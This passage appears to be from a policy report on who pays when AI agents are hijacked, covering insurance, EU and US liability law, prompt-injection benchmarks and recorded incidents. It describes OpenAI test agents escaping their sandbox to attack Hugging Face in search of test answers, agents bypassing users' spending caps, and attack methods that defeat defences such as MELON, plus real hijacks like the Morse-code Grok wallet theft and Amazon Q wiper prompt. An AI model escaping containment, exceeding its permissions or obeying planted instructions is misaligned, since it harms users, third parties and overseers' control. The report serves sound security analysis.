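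However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A company that loses data through a hijacked agent would more likely claim on a separate cyber policy, so what it can recover depends on that policy's wording.

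Akerlof's argument is one possible explanation for the exclusions. He used it to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As premiums rose, healthier people dropped out, which left insurers with sicker customers and a reason to raise premiums again. An insurer that can't tell careful deployers from careless ones faces the same problem. Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together, which could happen if a flaw in one popular agent affected thousands of policyholders on the same day.

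Insurance exclusions make a deployer bear more of its own losses, which gives it a stronger reason to limit what its agents can reach or to demand better terms from the vendor. But the deployer also loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems and rewarded it for improving them. Third parties are worse off if the deployer can't afford to compensate them.

### New laws in Europe and the United States

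The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Two EU laws directly concern insecure software.

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers can't use contract terms to escape liability, and they owe a victim no less when a hacker also contributed to the harm.

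This would raise the vendor's share of some losses, but the directive covers few of the losses that hijacked agents are most likely to cause. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. Under the directive, someone could therefore claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not if it only copied them to a criminal's server, because a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough for a claim. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so the directive wouldn't help the company whose takeover plans leaked. Other laws, including data protection law, might still apply.

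The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products before anyone is harmed. From 11 December 2027, when most of it applies, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. Breaking the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

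The Act covers software sold as a product, together with any remote processing it needs to work. Desktop agents and browser extensions should therefore be covered, but an agent that people use only through a website may not be. Regulators will have to decide how the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to prompt injection, which every vendor knows about but none can remove. A strict reading would keep most agents off the market, while a loose one would change little. The Act puts duties on the product's maker, which avoids the mistake of regulating only deployers.

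The United States has no equivalent federal law. Congress has several proposals, and the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with who pays. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

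Liability to third parties would address the losses that contracts handle worst. A hijack might count as an unintended action because the developer never meant the agent to obey a criminal, but the developer could argue that the criminal intended it. The user of a hijacked agent might not count as a third party.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The most prominent legal case about AI agents concerns a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*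 (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator, thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Neither account involves prompt injection or a criminal. Hugging Face was an unwilling victim, but the incident doesn't count as a breach here because this report's definition requires a real attacker. It also isn't evidence of how often criminals hijack agents.

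State legal action bears on whether an AI company pays when its agents harm someone who never agreed to the risk. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more information from OpenAI. California opened its own investigation in September and sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests more strictly, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

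One allegation closely resembles the problem Akerlof described. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, customers and the public were judging the company's safety on about a third of the incidents it knew about.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. It wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any resulting profits. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could arrive at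 a much larger number. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted individual pieces of misleading marketing as violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

The court has not ruled on any of this, and a victory for California would not settle who pays when a criminal hijacks an agent. OpenAI ran the July tests itself, so it can't blame an intruder. But if a customer's agent followed instructions in a planted email, the vendor could blame the criminal who wrote it, the deployer who gave the agent too much access, or the user who approved the action.

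## How often tests succeed in hijacking agents

Critics, vendors, sceptics and economists disagree about five factual questions: how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, how much harm real breaches have done, how many breaches go undetected, what security spending buys, and whether attackers are catching up with researchers. Tests mainly help answer the first. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that hijack the agent. Published rates range from 0% to almost 100%, and much of that spread comes from how testers set up the attack and what they count as one attempt.

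### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition, 464 members of the public competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives the results. Participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. No model resisted every attack. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from an earlier generation than the ones these companies now sell.

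The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as a mailbox or an online shop, coding agents, and agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant has to make the assistant mark a different email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

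The attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then checked that the agent's final reply showed no sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the agent's final reply, not the long record of its actions.

The published rates understate how often participants hijacked an agent, because a try counted as a failed attack if the agent did what the attacker wanted but then told the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of tries and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%, the highest of any model. Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it hid only about a quarter of its harmful actions, so participants hijacked it in roughly 2% of tries. Telling the user afterwards helps if the agent has only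 marked an email as read, but it is little help if the agent has already sent a file to a stranger.

Participants succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they think the scenarios may have resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, more artificial scenarios may overstate how easily agents can be hijacked in ordinary use.

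### What participants knew that criminals would not

The participants had several advantages over a criminal. They could see the whole conversation up to the point where the agent read their text, and they knew which action they had to make it take. A criminal emailing a stranger would have to guess what that person had asked the agent to do and which tools it had. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models.

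Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn that the rates do not measure how often attacks occur in the real world. Sceptics can fairly object when someone quotes the 8.5% figure as if it did. But the bound leaves out some attacks, since participants couldn't plant instructions in several places or build up an attack over several exchanges. A criminal can also regain some of the participants' advantages by buying the same product and practising on it.

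Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its model came out best. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't have favoured one company's model on purpose. About the same number of people attacked most of the models, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it.

### Attacks that work on several models

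After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who beats the best-defended model can therefore expect to beat many others with the same text. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words. All presented the conversation as a simulation that the attacker's text controlled, and together they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Even agents from competing vendors thus seem to lack the variety that protects Florêncio and Herley's careless internet users. The overlap may be exaggerated, though, because participants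 could adapt an attack from one model to another.

The most successful type of attack imitated the model's own reasoning and succeeded 4.3% of the time. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that writing style matters more than labels.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often on models with better scores, but with 13 models, a correlation this weak (−0.31) could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

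The pattern was clearer among models from the same company. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), and most often against the still smaller Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Buyers therefore can't assume that the most capable agent is the safest, and resistance won't necessarily improve as vendors make their models better at other things.

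### From one try to many

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each try has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | Rate per try | Chance after 10 tries | Chance after 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 139 |
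| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99% | 8 |

By this calculation, an attacker needs about 17 times as many tries to hijack an agent that is 17 times harder to hijack on each try. That is a real gain if each try costs money or risks discovery, but it matters much less if the attacker can send a thousand emails for free.

The formula is only a rough guide because some scenarios are much harder than others, so the tries are not independent. Participants made about 12,000 tries against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every try had had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their tries evenly, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken. The actual number was 24. Uneven effort explains some of the difference, but an attacker who needed one of those 24 might have made hundreds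 of tries without getting any closer.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported after the model's release in February 2026, show the same effect more directly. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, an attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first try. The formula gives a 79% chance of success within eight tries, but in the test it took 200 tries to reach that figure. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 tries to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards.

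Tries can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker, because a text that works once often works again. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model in the Arena worked at least half the time when Gray Swan reran them on that model. So an attacker who practises in private, finds one text that works and publishes only that one has much better odds than the average rate implies. If a thousand agents then read the page, it may hijack hundreds of them or none, rather than the five or so expected from independent tries at 0.5%.

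The rerun figure is probably higher than the rate at which a real planted page would hijack agents, because Gray Swan repeated each attack in the same scenario, while real users ask their agents for different things. But it suggests that the 2% success rate in the sceptics' invented example could be far too low for an attacker who tests attacks before using them.

### Attacks revised against a particular defence

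Developers can also add a defence to a model or train one into it, and many researchers have published methods for this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences. The team included Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the people who invented the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of known attacks or with automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

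Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker tailors to a particular defence. The attacker tries several texts on the defended model, revises the most promising ones, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrote the best attacks so far. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

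Two of the defences dealt only with jailbreaks. The table gives results for eight of the ten aimed at prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks passages for the model, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate filter to look for injections | Above 90% |
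| PIGuard | Uses a separate filter to look for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The filters failed because many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One was written as a routine office policy about deleting temporary files. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate messages. Microsoft's classifier might have done the same if it had been strict enough to stop EchoLeak.

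MELON failed for a different reason. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with only an order to summarise what the agent has read, and it relies on an injected instruction working both times. Attackers who knew this told the agent to ignore their instruction if it was summarising, so the harmful action appeared only in the first run.

People were better attackers than software. On a selection of cases that both attacked, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. A vendor that tests mainly with an automated attacker, as OpenAI did with Atlas, could miss attacks that people would find, although automated attackers have improved since 2025.

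The 95% and 96% figures are not comparable with the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, because the Arena counted every attempt, including the failures before a success. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a success if their attack eventually worked, however many revisions it took. The same agent could have a rate of 1% on the first measure and 95% on the second.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the filters, showed them how confident the filter was in each decision. They were testing whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and deliberately didn't consider how much that would cost. Their results therefore support the critics' view that a near-zero attack success rate in a defence's original paper is weak evidence of security. The results don't show whether a criminal would bother, which is what the sceptics want to know. Nasr and colleagues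 still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Figures for newer models

Vendors have published much lower rates for some of their 2026 models. The figures below are for models released between February and October. They do not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the newest models from the three leading companies. Anthropic did test Fable 5.2 for prompt injection, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety report on the model.

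The two figures for attacks on coding come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that went through Anthropic's 319-page report on Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Gray Swan's test and the browser agent, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
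|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, after 200 tries, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 tries | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
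| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

Only two pairs of figures in the table are directly comparable, because each pair comes from running the same test on two models. Attacks on coding succeeded about 80% less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, and attacks in Gray Swan's test succeeded almost two-thirds less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. These large improvements support the vendors' claim that they can keep making attacks harder. Bruce Schneier, one of the critics, acknowledged the change in a blog post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

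Comparisons across tests can easily mislead. Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's test allows for 15 tries, while Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the Arena is a rate per try, which by the formula above would become about 7% after 15. The attacks and scenarios may also have been quite different, so these figures don't prove that Opus 5 is more than three times as resistant. Likewise, the table doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is easier to hijack than Fable 5. OpenAI's figures do suggest that planted text is still a harder problem than a hostile user, because GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

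The zero for Opus 5's browser agent also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Criminals don't choose attacks at random, and will look for ones the test left out. Zenity hijacked Anthropic's browser extension at the Black Hat conference in August, shortly after Opus 5 came out, although the demonstration may have used an earlier model. Tests of the model also wouldn't find flaws in the software around it, such as the forged-click flaw that Manifold found in the same extension.

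The security company PromptArmor tests whether agents can be hijacked during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Its paper *FrontierBreach* describes this test as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from finding them. But if this is right, a model can resist every attack in the other known benchmarks and still be open to hijacking during ordinary office work.

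In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen. The team, which includes several Microsoft security researchers, identified nine ways in which injections differ, such as whether the user can see the text, whether it arrives in one piece, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most of the nine widely used benchmarks they checked covered only a small part of this range, and all nine together left 13% of the possible pairs of features untested. A benchmark with thousands of attacks can still be narrow if most of them work the same way.

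They also showed that the gaps affect results. They started from 40 cases in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, and generated variations with features the originals lacked. Some of the new attacks succeeded where the originals had failed. A company choosing between agents therefore still faces much of Akerlof's problem. Vendors now publish more numbers than they did when OpenAI hardened Atlas, but each still chooses many of its own tests, so a lower attack success rate may only mean an easier test.

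Attacks on an agent's memory are a particularly large gap in the tests. An agent may treat a stranger's email as untrusted when it first reads it, but if the email gets a false rule into the agent's memory, the agent may later treat that rule as trusted. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks whose effects carry over from one session to the next. The low attack success rates for the newest models therefore aren't evidence that they would resist an attack like GhostWriter.

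## Breaches on record compared with demonstrations

Tests measure how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, but a successful test attack harms no one. Assessing the harm hijacked agents have done requires looking at recorded cases. A good starting point is the survey by Brodt and colleagues, which covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Bruce Schneier, one of the critics, is a co-author.

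### Sorting the 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker first gets text into the model's input, then bypasses the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The text may then cause the model to explore the system, store the text in memory, fetch new orders from the attacker and spread the attack to other systems. The last stage is the harm, such as the theft of a file. None of the three cases from 2023 went through more than three stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 went through four or five.

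The paper's total for attacks with at least four stages is 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the yearly counts are added up. The figure of 15 probably covers only 2025 and January 2026.

The number of stages shows how elaborate an attack was, not whether it harmed anyone. The abstract describes the 36 cases as "studies and real-world incidents", but other passages call them all incidents, and some later summaries call them real-world attacks. Most of the products attacked were real, but nearly all the attackers were researchers.

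| Type of case | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Test by researchers, a security company or a newspaper | 35 | EchoLeak, Devin, AgentHopper |
| Contest in which money changed hands | 1 | Freysa |
| Breach with an unwilling victim | 0 | |

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 its makers told it never to give the money away, then invited the public to talk it into doing so. The 482nd attempt worked, and the winner took about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such an attack. It doesn't count as a breach here because the makers had offered the money as a prize, so there was no unwilling victim.

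One of the 35 tests is The Guardian's December 2024 trial of hidden text on ChatGPT's search tool. According to the survey's reference list, such text "led to documented cryptocurrency theft", but the theft in the newspaper's article was a separate case. A programmer had lost about $2,500 after using code suggested by ChatGPT that secretly sent away the programmer's credentials.

Brodt and colleagues cite another theft that isn't in their table. In March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. According to a crypto.news headline, someone scammed the agent into sending the money. According to The Block's headline, a hacker gained access to the dashboard that operators use to control the agent. If The Block is right, the thief could give the agent orders as its owner would and didn't need to trick it.

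The survey includes no breaches, but some may have occurred. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them published by researchers, and left out at least one real attack from the period, on Amazon's coding agent.

### Cases with a real attacker

The next table lists ten well-known cases in which real attackers targeted AI agents or the software around them. It excludes accidents without an attacker, such as the OpenAI model that spent test tokens without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*) and the assistant that showed a chief executive's bank data to colleagues (Ancell, 2026, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*).

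| Cause | Date | Product | Way in | Model hijacked? | Victims and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked model | May 2026 | Grok and Bankrbot | A post in Morse code | Yes | One wallet lost $155,000 to $200,000, and about 80% came back |
| Hijacked model, then poisoned package | February 2026 | Cline | Probably the title of a bug report | Probably | About 4,000 downloads of unwanted software, no known data theft |
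| Uncertain | May 2026 | Bankr | Unclear | Suspected | 14 wallets lost about $150,000 |
| Uncertain | March 2025 | AIXBT | The operators' dashboard, or a trick | Disputed | The agent's wallet lost about $100,000 |
| Misused credentials | July 2025 | Amazon Q Developer | An access token with too many permissions | No | No known harm |
| Stolen credentials | August 2025 | Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | No | Possibly more than 700 organisations lost customer records |
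| Stolen credentials | April 2026 | Context.ai and Vercel | A stolen connection to a Google account | No | Some Vercel customers' data, offered for $2 million |
| Poisoned package | August 2025 | Nx | An altered release | Not as the way in | More than 1,000 working GitHub tokens exposed |
| Poisoned add-ons | Early 2026 | OpenClaw | Malicious skills | Mostly no | Unknown |
| Ordinary bug | April 2026 | Flowise | A flaw that let strangers run code | No | Unknown |

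Only the first case is a clear breach by hijack. The Cline case probably is too, and two others might be.

### The Morse code theft

The theft took place on X on 4 May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on X. Bankrbot, an agent from the company Bankr, trades and sends cryptocurrency on plain-language requests. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* (2026) reconstructs the theft from public posts and the blockchain, the public ledger that records every transfer.

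Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including Grok's. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, so Grok could spend the money in its wallet by posting a sentence. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that no one at xAI administered the wallet.

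The wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave it wider rights to transfer funds. BeInCrypto says the token was a gift that the attacker exploited. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code, mixed with confusing formatting. Grok translated the message and posted it in plain English.

The translation was an order to Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. Bankrbot carried out the order because it came from the account that controlled the money. The tokens were worth between $155,000 and $200,000 at the time.

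An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, in which someone uses one language model to inject instructions into another. Bankr left that rule out when it rewrote the agent. It has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and wallet owners can also stop Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X.

In CryptoSlate's view, a spending limit, a list of approved recipients or a request for human confirmation would have changed the outcome. The case supports the vendors' argument for limiting what a hijacked agent can do. But the agent must not be able to change or bypass these checks. In a November 2026 demonstration, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed a user's own rules and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

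0xDeployer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with DRB's community. If the attacker kept that share, the final loss was between $31,000 and $40,000. It is hard to say who bore the loss, because the wallet belonged in practice to a chatbot. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists holders of the token among those harmed.

The blockchain proves that the transfer happened, but the Morse code post has been deleted and CryptoSlate couldn't examine it. The attacker's wording is therefore known only from other people's posts. Two other accounts of the theft add little independent confirmation. An AI wrote the summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), and the AI Incident Database entry relies on two press reports.

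Later in May an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. Bankr confirmed the number and promised to repay users in an announcement quoted in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the loss at $150,000. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited Bankrbot's trust in Grok. He linked the attacker to three wallets that together held about $440,000.

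Bankr's advice to its users points to another possible cause. It told victims to scan their computers for malware and to abandon their wallets, because the attacker might have their seed phrases (the master passwords that generate a wallet's keys). An attacker who had only tricked an agent into sending money wouldn't normally have anyone's seed phrase. Bankr may just have been careful, but this case can't count as a confirmed hijack until the company publishes a full explanation.

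### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent with five million installs, according to its makers. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the report's title went directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user a command line.

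The sorting agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the tokens, a kind of password, that Cline used to publish new versions. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the program that built Cline's nightly test release, and that program had the tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and describes it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). An attacker who hijacked the sorting agent could fill the shared store with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with tampered ones. The nightly program would load these and expose its tokens. Since the tokens for test versions also worked for ordinary releases, the attacker could then send malicious software to all of Cline's users.

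Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach someone. He got no real answer, so he published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes.

By then someone had probably already broken in. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan had noticed strange failures in the nightly program, with traces that matched a tool he had published for tampering with stored files. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working tokens. Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but in one case it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool.

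The new version was identical to the old one except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking the user. This version stayed online for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines compromised may be lower than the headline's 4,000, because automated systems also download packages and one developer may do so several times.

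Cline says that the attacker took no user data and that OpenClaw posed no security risk. But the case was still a minor breach, because an unknown number of people ended up with an agent they hadn't chosen, one that could have full access to their computers.

It is less certain that the attack began with a hijack. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says a bug hunter came across Khan's public test before he announced the flaw, and used it to hijack the sorting agent. Willison (2026) also treats the hijack as the cause. Cline explains how an attacker could have stolen the token, but its post-mortem doesn't include a record of the malicious bug report.

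The critics can cite this case as strong evidence even though the harm was small. Cline left a serious report unaddressed for 39 days, and users escaped worse only because the intruder chose to install something harmless. The intruder could have delivered password-stealing software to the same people in the same way. The flaw was also avoidable, since an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need to run commands. Cline has said any future version will be read-only.

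### Attacks that did not need to fool a model

Attackers got into most of the products in the table by familiar methods. In the Amazon Q case of July 2025, the attacker used a familiar method to deliver a new kind of payload, a prompt. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media they had proposed a change to the public code of Amazon's coding extension on 13 July and had then received administrator credentials. They added the prompt to the code, and Amazon included it in the version released on 17 July.

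The prompt told Amazon Q to "clean" the system by deleting the user's files and the storage, servers and user accounts in the user's Amazon cloud, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting every version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token with too many permissions gave the attacker access. The malicious code reached customers, but a syntax error stopped it from running. No model followed the prompt, so this was only an attempted hijack. If the code had run, training the model to ignore instructions in web pages and emails might not have helped, because the prompt came from inside Amazon's own software.

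Stolen credentials caused the breach with the most victims in the table. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and passes their details to the company's customer database. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy records from its customers' Salesforce databases, without using the chatbot itself. Google's security researchers estimated that this may have affected more than 700 organisations.

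Something similar happened to Vercel, a web hosting company, according to *Awesome AI Agent Attacks* (webpro255, 2026), a public list of incidents. Malware infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, which makes AI office tools. A Vercel employee had connected one of those tools to a work Google account and granted it every permission it requested. The attacker used that connection to get into Vercel's internal systems, and someone later offered the stolen data for sale for $2 million. In both cases the thieves used access that customers had granted to an AI product and didn't need to interact with its model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the breaches. Narrower permissions would have limited them.

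In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a tool that helps programmers build software. The malware searched programmers' computers for passwords and posted them publicly on GitHub. If a computer had an AI coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, the malware prompted it to help with the search, though some agents refused. The malware was already running on the computer, so the agents only saved the attackers some work. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens among the stolen data.

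In February 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 "skills", add-ons that teach the AI agent OpenClaw new tasks, and found that 341 were malicious. Most of these included instructions to install another program first, which was really password-stealing software. The attacks worked mainly by deceiving users rather than the agent. Koi did not count how many people fell victim to them.

The remaining breaches involved ordinary software bugs. webpro255's list has 28 entries dated 7 to 24 April 2026. About a dozen describe real attacks by outsiders, and none of those began with prompt injection. Attackers exploited a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building agents, that let anyone run code on an unprotected server. At least 12,000 copies of Flowise were reachable online. Attackers also used a missing password check in nginx-ui, a tool for managing web servers, to take over the servers through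 a connection meant for AI agents.

One reported loss on the list has a different cause. Some developers send their agents' requests through cheap intermediary services that pass them on to various AI models. Researchers tested 428 of these services and found that 26 inserted harmful commands into the model's reply before returning it. One customer reportedly lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency when an agent carried out such a command, although nobody had fooled the model.

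### How often hijacks happen and what they cost

Cryptocurrency offers the best comparison with ordinary crime because the blockchain makes thefts public. SlowMist lists 2,360 attacks on cryptocurrency projects. Twenty entries from around October 2026 add up to about $36 million in losses, and none of them involved a hijacked agent. Most came from programming flaws or stolen keys. The Morse code theft would rank near the middle of those 20 by size.

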